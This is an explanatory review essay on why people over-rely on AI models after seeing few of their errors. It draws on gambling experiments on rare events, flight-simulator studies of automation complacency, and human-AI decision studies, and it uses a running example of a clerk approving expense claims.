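# Over-reliance on AI models that people have rarely seen fail

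## The concern and how it is studied

Over-reliance on an AI model means following its output when it is wrong, even though the person could have recognized the error or found it by checking. Psychologists studied the same problem in aviation and hospitals long before chatbots existed. One suspected cause is that people judge a model by the cases they have watched it handle, which may include very few mistakes.

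Suppose a clerk approves expense claims in a city office, and the office installs a model that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The clerk checks the first 20 claims by hand and finds that the model was right on all of them. On claim 21, the model recommends payment, but the receipt is a duplicate of an old one. The clerk would discover this by spending five minutes with the file.

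The concern is that the clerk, having seen few errors, will trust the model more, stop spending the five minutes on checking, and pay the duplicate. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others. A clerk might trust the model and still check its work because an auditor reads the files. Another clerk might stop checking despite distrusting the model, because 300 claims are still waiting.

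Much of the evidence people cite shows reliance on AI but not whether rarely seeing it fail is the cause. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots to look things up, cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had an AI to consult, and did worse. The experiment compared people with and without an AI, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the AI's past record. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who in 2025 trusted a computer model's predictions unconditionally, including some that the researchers knew to be wrong. That observation doesn't show whether the clinicians trusted the model because they had seen no errors in earlier cases.

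### Why the errors may be rare

The concern here is about the "example cases" a person learns from, which are the cases the clerk sees before or while deciding how far to rely on the model. Experimenters also speak of "training" their participants, but calling these cases "training data" could cause confusion, because in machine learning that term normally means the material engineers use to fit a model. The shown error rate is the share of example cases the model gets wrong, and the true error rate is the share it gets wrong in later use.

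People may see no errors from a model for several reasons. The model may be good. If it errs on one claim in 5,000, then 20 correct cases represent its accuracy fairly, and a clerk who checks lightly may be using the time sensibly, depending on what a wrong payment costs. The sample may also be too small, since a model that errs on one claim in 20 would still process 20 claims without a mistake more than a third of the time. Or somebody may have selected the cases. A vendor might demonstrate the model on claims it has already tried, or the office might take examples from the material engineers used to train the model, on which it makes fewer errors than on new claims.

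A small or selected sample can give the clerk a false picture of the model. If the clerk has seen few failures because the model really is accurate, the picture is true, but the clerk may still stop checking its work. Control-room experiments study this as complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Seeing another 200 ordinary claims would mostly fix the problem of a small sample, but another 200 from the vendor's folder would only make the clerk surer of the same wrong figure.

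Examples that hide a model's errors can be chosen without any wish to deceive. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used a tutorial of ten examples, shown with a model's verdicts, to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews. All ten came from the model's training set, and the model had classified each correctly. Its accuracy on unseen reviews was 86.3%, so it would have misclassified one or two of ten new reviews on average. The researchers warned that a model's behaviour in a tutorial may differ from its behaviour on unseen data. In a later phase, participants who could see the model's verdicts classified only a little over 70% of new reviews correctly. Copying the model every time would have given them about 86%, so they were not following it blindly. Flawless examples evidently do not guarantee over-reliance, at least on a task this unfamiliar to participants.

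The choice of cases can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers deliberately included many cases where the model's confidence was low, and models that scored 83% and 84% on held-out data were right on only 75% of the cases participants saw.

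The model's true error rate may change after the clerk has formed an opinion of it. Accuracy often drops when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data, a difference engineers call "distribution shift". People may not notice the drop. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which participants relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse.

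### Over-reliance, under-reliance and their errors

Suppose the clerk writes down "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the model's recommendation, and the two differ. Either the clerk or the model is right, and the clerk can then switch or keep the first answer, which gives four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets these out, following an earlier scheme by Schemmer and colleagues.

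| Clerk's first answer | Model's answer | What the clerk does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Holds | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Holds | Under-reliance |

Researchers do not all define over-reliance the same way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. The table counts only cases where the person had the right answer and gave it up. A definition between these two would count cases where the person could have known or found out that the recommendation was wrong. It would include the clerk who never formed a view of claim 21 because the model had already supplied an answer.

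People can also rely on AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they got only 49.8% of the questions right after seeing its answers.

The older terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from research on automated alarms and decision aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation. Participants made both kinds of error in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. When the prescribing software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no software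 did, and they also acted on false alerts. When the software was correct, it cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. Paying claim 21 would be a commission error. If the model had only raised alarms and had not flagged the duplicate, the same payment would be an omission error.

A serious objection to counting errors this way is that the count can improve while decisions get worse. Imagine 100 claims on which the clerk and the model disagree. The model is right on 80 of them, but the clerk cannot tell which 80. Following the model every time gives 80 correct decisions and 20 instances of over-reliance. Following it on a random half reduces over-reliance to 10 instances, but also reduces correct decisions to 50.

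In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but the original researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting bad advice, which suggests too much. To resolve this, Guo, Wu and colleagues compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They then separate the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the score lost by following it in the wrong cases.

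Example cases without errors could harm the clerk's judgment in two ways. They may make the model seem better than it is, and they don't show the clerk what sort of claim it gets wrong. A warning about the model's average accuracy would address only the first problem.

### A learning phase, then a test

Most of the relevant experiments have two phases. In the learning phase, people work through cases and find out how well the model did. In the test phase, they decide more cases with the model's help, and the researchers have arranged for some of its answers to be wrong.

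The pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues is close to the smallest possible version of this design. It asked 121 people to decide whether to grant loans. Participants practised on three applications and learned the correct decision after each, so they could see that the AI had been wrong on one. They then judged twelve more without feedback, four of which came with wrong recommendations. The AI's error rate was therefore one in three in both phases. Matching the rates made sense for comparing types of explanation, which was the study's aim, but it cannot show what happens when the examples make the model look more accurate than it is. Testing that requires varying the learning phase while keeping the test phase fixed.

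Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how seeing a model's accuracy affects people's reliance on it. With a model's help, 1,042 online workers predicted whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then saw their own accuracy and the model's. In the next 20 cases, every group got the same model predictions, 80% of them correct, so any difference in the groups' behaviour had to come from what they had learned earlier. Those who had seen higher accuracy followed the model more, whether the researchers had initially told them it was 50% or 90% accurate.

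The 100% group was in the same position as the clerk after claim 20, so its result is fairly direct evidence that a clean record raises reliance. But participants learned only the total score, not which predictions were wrong, and reading a score may affect people differently from watching a model fail. The measure also counted every time participants followed the model, whether it was right or wrong, so a higher figure does not by itself show over-reliance.

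In other studies, all participants first see the AI give only correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Because every radiologist had seen the same ten correct suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much these increased a willingness to follow the AI that may have been there from the start.

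### Counting switches

If the clerk has already written "pay" and the model also recommends payment, the final answer will be "pay" whether the clerk reveres the model or ignores it. Agreement of that kind carries no information about reliance. Guo and colleagues build the point into their definition, which makes reliance a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final answer = model's answer, given that the person's first answer ≠ model's answer)

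Reliance is undefined when the person's and the model's answers match from the start. Studies therefore usually have the person answer first, then see the model's answer and decide whether to switch. Yin and colleagues used this procedure to compute the agreement fraction, which is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the model's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer.

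The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can give quite different impressions. Suppose a clerk and a model initially disagree on 10 claims out of 40. If the clerk switches on two of the ten, the agreement fraction is 80% and the switch fraction is 20%. If the clerk switches on six, agreement rises only to 90%, while switching triples to 60%. In the speed-dating experiment, among people told that the model's accuracy was 50%, the effect of the earlier record was barely significant for the agreement fraction (p = 0.032) but highly significant for the switch fraction (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁹).

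A switch fraction mixes good switches with bad ones, so newer studies separate cases by whether the model was right. They measure how often people who began with a wrong answer took the model's correct one, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it when the model was wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports both measures for two tasks. Non-experts judging art kept their correct answers about 67% of the time and accepted needed corrections about 31% of the time. Professionals judging skin conditions kept 85% of their correct answers but accepted only 10% of needed corrections. In the art task, people who did well when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct, so some of the apparent vigilance in such data is probably stubbornness.

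The answer-first procedure makes people work out their own answer before they see the model's. If the chain holds, people who have come to trust the model skip this work. Laboratory switching rates may therefore understate over-reliance in offices like the clerk's, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used the answer-first procedure and 20 used novices. Switching rates also miss most omission errors, because when an alarm stays silent there is no answer to switch to. This is why the prescribing experiment needed a comparison group without the software.

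Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the model, but trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. The two moved together in the speed-dating experiments, but students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. A higher trust rating after a run without errors is therefore evidence that trust has risen, but it does not show whether people have stopped checking. Records of real chatbot conversations do not settle this either because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users typed next but not most of their beliefs or later decisions.

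## What a run of correct answers can show

The clerk who has checked 20 claims and found no mistakes has learned something about the model, though probably less than it feels like.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If claims arrive at random and the model gets each one wrong with the same probability, p, the chance of seeing no errors in n claims is (1 − p)^n. For a model that errs on 5% of claims, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is then 0.95^20, or about 36%.

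The clerk, by contrast, knows the record and wants to find the error rate. One approach is to rule out every error rate that would produce 20 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. So at the conventional 95% confidence level, the model could still be wrong on about one claim in seven.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3. For 20 claims the shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high. For 300 claims without an error it gives 1%. To establish that the model errs on no more than one claim in 5,000, the clerk would need to check about 15,000 claims without finding a mistake, which would take 1,250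 hours at five minutes per claim.

The upper bound is a pessimistic figure. A best guess requires an assumption about which error rates were plausible before the first claim. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely (a "uniform prior"), the expected error rate after n correct claims is 1/(n + 2), which for 20 claims is 1/22, or 4.5%. An error on claim 21 would nearly double the estimate, to 2/23. But a uniform prior is an odd assumption for a commercial product, because it makes a model that is wrong nine times in ten as likely as one that is nearly always right. If a clerk's earlier information was equivalent to seeing one error in 100 claims, the clerk's estimate would start at 1% and fall only to 0.8% after 20 correct claims.

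Twenty correct claims in a row are good evidence that a model isn't terrible, since a model that errs on 20% of claims would get 20 right in a row only about 1% of the time. But they do little to distinguish a good model from a very good one. A model with a 1% error rate gets through 20 claims without an error 82% of the time, only 2.3 times as often as a model with a 5% error rate. Over the next 300 claims, though, the model with the 1% error rate would make about three mistakes and the other about 15.

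Small samples also lead more people to underestimate how often a rare event happens than to overestimate it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source where some event has a 10% chance. About 285 of them see the event twice, which is the expected number. Another 323 see it more often, but 392 see it once or never. The average is still two, because some people see the event far more than twice. The imbalance grows for rarer events. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, calculates that when an event has a 5% chance, most samples of 13 or fewer don't contain it at all. If a model got 5% of claims wrong, most clerks who checked 13 claims would therefore see no errors, even if the claims were chosen at random.

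### Learning the odds from experience

Psychologists have studied how people act on samples like these mostly by having them gamble for small sums. Their main finding, called the description-experience gap, is that people tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds of a gamble, and too little when they learn the odds by watching outcomes.

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev published experiments in which people chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen and could learn what each button gave only by pressing it. In one problem, the safe button always gave 3 points, while the risky button gave 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. People chose the risky button 63% of the time. In an older study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose participants read the odds, only 20% chose the risky option.

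*Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) discusses more of the problems. When people could win 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of winning 32, they gambled only 28% of the time. When the same numbers were losses, they gambled 60% of the time. Both results make sense if people gave the 10% event little weight, because a rare win would then attract them less and a rare loss would deter them less.

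Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, these people had learned by experience and had made hundreds of choices instead of one. To separate these two differences, Hertwig and colleagues gave 50 students written odds and gave another 50 a pair of buttons to sample for free, as often as they liked, before making a single choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so every percentage comes from 25 people. Any outcome not listed in the table is zero.

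| First option | Second option | Chose first option after reading the odds | Chose first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
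| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if experience reduces the influence of the rarer outcome, and it was statistically significant in all but the second. The students who sampled also made choices similar to those of Barron and Erev's participants, so repeated choosing did not cause the difference.

The third problem is closest to the clerk's situation. Its first option is slightly better on average, because a 10% chance of losing 32 points is an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

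Reading the odds first does not necessarily prevent this. Erev describes an experiment in which people knew from the start that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before seeing any outcomes, about half took the certain loss. After five rounds with feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time. In the speed-dating experiment, the model's record still had an effect when its accuracy was announced.

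### Small samples and recency

Hertwig and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that people take few samples. Their students drew a median of 15 times per problem, across both buttons. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, the median student tried that button seven times, and 18 of the 25 never saw the prize. What students saw strongly affected their choices. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its true odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

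Later work confirms that people usually take small samples. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the raw data of dozens of experiments. When people could sample freely, they drew a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared. Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest single cause of the description-experience gap.

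The second proposed cause is recency, meaning that people give more weight to what they saw last. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half, the later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half 59%.

The evidence for recency is weaker. In the data Wulff and colleagues pooled, it appeared when people chose when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One explanation they consider is that people stop when the evidence looks settled, which would make the last few draws match the choice even if nobody forgot the earlier ones.

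This matters for the clerk, who also decides when to stop checking. Suppose the clerk checks every claim until ten in a row turn out right. If the model is wrong on one claim in five, this takes about 42 claims on average, including about eight errors. A clerk who remembers the full record will know that the model is poor, but one who judges only by the last ten claims may think it is reliable.

Erev argues that people look back for situations resembling the present one and choose what worked best then, so even after long experience they may rely on only a handful of relevant cases. He also rejects the idea that people overweight whatever happened last. In the experiments he reviews, people's choices reflected a rare outcome least about three rounds after it occurred and most 11 to 16 rounds after.

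### When people have seen the true frequencies

Small samples do not seem to fully explain why people give rare events less weight when they learn from experience than when they read the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this with 121 students in the Boston area. They first adjusted the prizes until each student was indifferent between a fairly safe gamble and a riskier one with a rare large win. Some students then chose between the two from written odds. The others opened two virtual boxes of 100 balls each and looked at every ball before choosing a box to draw from. They had pencil and paper, and most kept a tally. Of these students, 38% chose the gamble with the rare win, compared with 56% of those who read the odds.

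Wulff and colleagues found a weighted average gap of 14.8 percentage points in experiments that had reduced or eliminated sampling error. Individual results ranged so widely, from 3.5 to 26.1 points, that the method clearly matters. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points in two experiments where everyone's sample matched the true odds exactly. Rakow and colleagues found a gap of only 4.8 points when they gave one person a written description of what another had sampled.

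Some of what remains may be sensible behaviour. A person who reads "10%" knows the odds, but a person who has seen two losses in 20 draws has only an estimate. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) found in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that people's choices respond to this difference in how conclusive the information is. This reasonably explains the results of ordinary sampling experiments, but it works less well for Barron and Ursino's students, who had seen every ball in the box.

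Sample size is therefore probably not the clerk's only problem. A clerk who has seen 15 errors in 300 claims has a fair estimate of a model's 5% error rate, but may still check its work less than a colleague who read the same figure in an audit.

### Estimating a risk and acting on it

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people can neglect a rare loss in their choices even while overestimating how likely it is. Their 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 3 points. After each choice from round 51 on, the students also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come next.

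The estimates averaged 27%, well above the frequency the students had seen. If they had acted on that figure, they would have expected to lose 5.4 points a round by gambling and avoided it, but they gambled 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students individually overestimated how often the loss occurred and still gambled as if it hardly mattered, so the mismatch was not produced by averaging over different people.

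Big losses made students more careful. Across the whole experiment, they gambled on 56% of the rounds that followed a big loss and 77% of the others. Yet they rated another big loss as less likely just after one had occurred (18%) than at other times (28%).

*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same split in three larger experiments and offers a way to reconcile it. Most participants seemed to think that the losses followed a pattern. They tried to guess whether each round would bring a loss, so their estimates rose and fell with the time since the last one. Because estimates can go much further above the true 15% chance than below it, widely varying estimates will average too high. And since people expected no loss on most rounds, they mostly gambled. At the end, participants recalled about 15 big losses on average,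 when there had been 18.

People's estimates of how often a model fails may also depend on how they are asked. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, found that people who had learned odds from experience reported them more accurately as frequencies than as percentages. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a clerk how many of the last 100 claims the model got wrong than by asking for a percentage.

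Blavatskyy offers a simpler explanation that doesn't assume a belief in patterns, suggesting that people pick whichever option is more likely to come out ahead on a single try, no matter by how much. In Barron and Yechiam's task, the gamble beats the certain loss 85% of the time, so someone following this rule would take it even if they knew the odds. The rule also predicts indifference between a 25% chance of 3 points and a 20% chance of 4, and Barron and Erev's participants split 49% to 51%. It does not explain why people so often choose differently when they read the odds.

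On either account, a clerk could sincerely say that the model gets one claim in ten wrong and still approve each claim without opening the file, because that one is probably fine. Barron and Yechiam did find some link between estimates and behavior, since students who gave higher estimates tended to gamble less. But asking clerks how often they think the model errs would be a poor substitute for counting how often they open the file.

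### From gambles to AI models

The clerk's decision resembles the gambles. Checking a claim always takes a little time, while skipping the check usually does no harm but occasionally leads to a wrong payment. The clerk faces this choice repeatedly and learns the odds mainly from experience, so the gambling results suggest that clerks will check less than they would if they had only read the error rate. This is an inference, because the people in these experiments were pressing buttons for small sums and had no model to supervise.

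Some evidence supports extending the result. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) lists differences between description and experience in medical judgments, consumer choice and visual search, though these do not all involve neglect of rare events. It reports an average gap of 13.3 points for gambles in which the rare outcome had a probability of 5% or less. A survey covered in the section on coding agents also fits the pattern, since people who had encountered failures by AI agents rated such failures as less serious.

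But the laboratory task leaves out a lot. Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience* that researchers have mostly studied such decisions with two options and numerical feedback. The buttons were also unmarked, so participants began with no idea what to expect, whereas the clerk has probably heard a sales pitch, read the news and used a chatbot.

The most worrying difference is that Barron and Yechiam's students saw every outcome, including what the button they had not pressed would have paid, while a clerk who pays a duplicate claim without checking may never learn of the mistake. Suppose the clerk cuts back to checking one claim in ten, chosen at random. Over 300 claims, a model with a 5% error rate makes about 15 mistakes. The clerk will find one or two of them on average and has about a 21% chance of finding none. Checking less makes the model look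 better because the clerk finds fewer of its errors, and a clerk who forgets how few claims they checked may take that as a reason to check even less. The gambling experiments with full feedback cannot produce this cycle, so they may understate the problem.

The clerk also has some advantages over the gambler. One is being able to open the file, whereas a gambler cannot inspect the next draw before betting on it. Another is that the model's errors may cluster in cases that a person could recognize. Suppose 2% of claims contain a duplicate receipt, and the model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 20 claims has a 67% chance of including no duplicates. In that case, the 14% upper bound still holds for the model's average error rate, but the clerk has learned nothing about its error rate on duplicates, which is 100%.

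But a clerk who knew about this weakness and could spot a suspicious receipt at a glance would need to open only about six files in 300. That would take half an hour, instead of the 25 hours needed to check all 300.

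## Monitoring automation that almost never fails

The students in the gambling experiments had no machine to supervise. Pilots do, and researchers have used simple flight simulators to study complacency.

### A computer that watches the gauges

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether automation makes people complacent by giving 24 adults three tasks to do at once on a computer screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main ones at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted from its normal position, which meant something had gone wrong.

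A computer caught most of these faults, lighting a red warning and correcting the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

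For one group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of the 16 (87.5%) for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For another group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After ten blocks, the researchers turned off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments, with 40 people in all, that compared people monitoring a computer of constant reliability with people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The groups had spotted faults about equally well when practising without the computer, and they did not differ significantly in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. The gap opened after about 20 minutes.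 After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of these faults, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Once the computer stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

The experiment gives little direct support to the idea that people check a machine less because it rarely fails. In the 1992 data, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not differ significantly from people whose computer missed two. Over any two blocks, the varying computer missed nine faults, exactly the average for the two constant ones, so the difference between the varying and constant groups came from how the failures were spread over time. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), however, summarizes the 1993 paper as finding the most complacency when reliability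 was both high and constant.

The system corrected any fault that nobody caught within ten seconds, so someone who wasn't watching could easily have noticed far fewer than seven failures per block. That person would have thought the computer was better than it was, much as the clerk does after cutting back on checks.

The researchers had predicted their result from Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form a view of a device when they first use it, and that every later encounter that goes the same way strengthens the view. If a computer's performance keeps changing, the view never settles. If this is right, a model that gets one claim in 20 wrong month after month might make the clerk complacent even though its errors are easy to see. Training with deliberate failures, which the next section covers, is one attempt to prevent this.

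### Having something else to do

In the 1993 paper, the difference disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. They then caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People therefore stopped watching the gauges closely only when the computer's reliability was constant and they also had something else to watch.

Later research mostly supports this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the failures. In two other studies, moving the automated task to the centre of the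 screen did not solve the problem. People seem to decide, perhaps without noticing, that looking elsewhere is more useful.

The clerk's 300 waiting claims are in effect competing tasks, because checking one file for five minutes leaves less time for the others. The simulator results suggest that the same clerk, using the same model, would check a good deal more if no other claims were waiting.

### Aids that fail once

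A computer that misses one fault in eight is less reliable than real aircraft systems. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to the reliability of those systems in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions.

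The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. They also monitored it worse as they gained experience with it and when its displays took more mental effort to read. Bailey (2004) reports in his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were poorer monitors overall.

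These results fit the concern about rarely seen errors much better than the 1992 experiment does. Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the whole job by hand.

But other explanations are possible. Three sessions of watching displays on which almost nothing happens would bore most people, and people miss rare targets even without a machine's help, as the section on cancer screening describes. The link between trust and poor monitoring is a correlation, so inattentive people may have come to trust the system because they noticed fewer problems. It also isn't obvious that people should watch a nearly perfect system closely.

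### When missing a failure is not a mistake

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this last point into a general objection to calling people complacent. They objected that the term blames people for missing a signal, when a system that rarely fails deserves only occasional attention. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

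In the simulator, a fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at them every 20 seconds would miss about half of the faults the computer missed. Glancing that often would still be right if the joystick and fuel tasks needed the rest of their time. To show complacency, researchers therefore need a standard for how often people should look at the gauges, and evidence that they looked less often than that.

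For a decision like the clerk's, the standard is fairly simple. Let p be the share of claims the model gets wrong, s the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check. A check saves p × s × L on average, so it pays when

p × s × L > c

Suppose a wrong payment costs the office $500, and a check takes five minutes of the clerk's time, which costs $5, and finds 80% of errors. A check is then worth making if the model gets more than 1.25% of claims wrong. If the error rate is 2%, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500, or $8. But a clerk who believes the rate is 0.5% will expect a check to save only $2 and will skip it.

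Whether the clerk is making a mistake depends on whether that belief is true. If the model errs on 0.5% of claims, checking all 300 would cost $1,500 and save $600 on average, so the clerk should approve them unopened. An auditor who later finds an error may well call the clerk complacent, but one error doesn't make the policy a bad one, since there was a 78% chance of at least one among the 300.

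If the true rate is 2%, checking all 300 would still cost $1,500 but would save $2,400. Skipping the checks would then leave the clerk, or the office, $900 worse off, even though the clerk reasoned well from a wrong estimate of the rate. This case matters most for the effect of example cases. Telling the clerk to be more vigilant would not address it, because the clerk needs a better estimate.

Twenty correct claims don't justify believing that the error rate is 0.5%. If a check catches an error 80% of the time, the clerk would have to check 299 claims in a row without finding an error to rule out an error rate of 1.25% or more at the 95% confidence level.

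When L is very large, checking is worthwhile even at a tiny p. Aerossurance describes a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015, when track workers walked back to their site after lunch without first having trains stopped. They had walked the other way earlier with trains running, and nothing had happened. The workers agreed that complacency was a factor, and the rule supports their view. L was several lives, and one uneventful walk is almost no evidence that p was small enough to justify skipping the check.

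The rule probably understates the value of checking a new model, because the clerk also learns from early checks how often the model errs. It also doesn't account for the clerk spending the five minutes while the office loses the $500. A clerk with a daily quota might therefore skip checks that the office would want done. Moray and Inagaki's remark about system design applies here too, since the office sets the quota.

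### Do the simulator studies meet the objection?

Researchers can answer Moray and Inagaki by working out how often people should have checked and showing that they checked less. They can also compare groups that should have checked equally often and show that their rates of checking differed.

In Bailey and Scerbo's main comparison, participants monitored a more reliable system less closely, but a more reliable system needs less monitoring. They may well have cut back too far, but this result alone can't show that. Even the decline in monitoring with experience could partly reflect participants learning, correctly, that failures were rare.

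The 1992 experiment provides better evidence because, for some participants, the computer missed seven faults every ten minutes, so failures were not too rare to be worth watching for. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they handled the joystick and the fuel. This suggests that people who caught more faults did not perform worse on those other tasks, although a study with 24 participants could have missed a modest drop in performance.

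The last 20 minutes are the most informative because the computer was catching no faults for anyone. Every participant had the same reason to watch the gauges, yet those who had previously seen the computer perform at a constant level still caught fewer faults. This is close to the ideal design, in which groups learn under different conditions and then take the same test. The main weakness is that the researchers had told everyone to focus on the other two tasks without saying how much a missed fault mattered.

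*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which weakens the argument that a reliable system needs less monitoring. People whose automation had constant, high reliability did monitor less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

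### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known study of this problem with an AI model, Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, took place outside the laboratory. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to review 44 job applications and decide which applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

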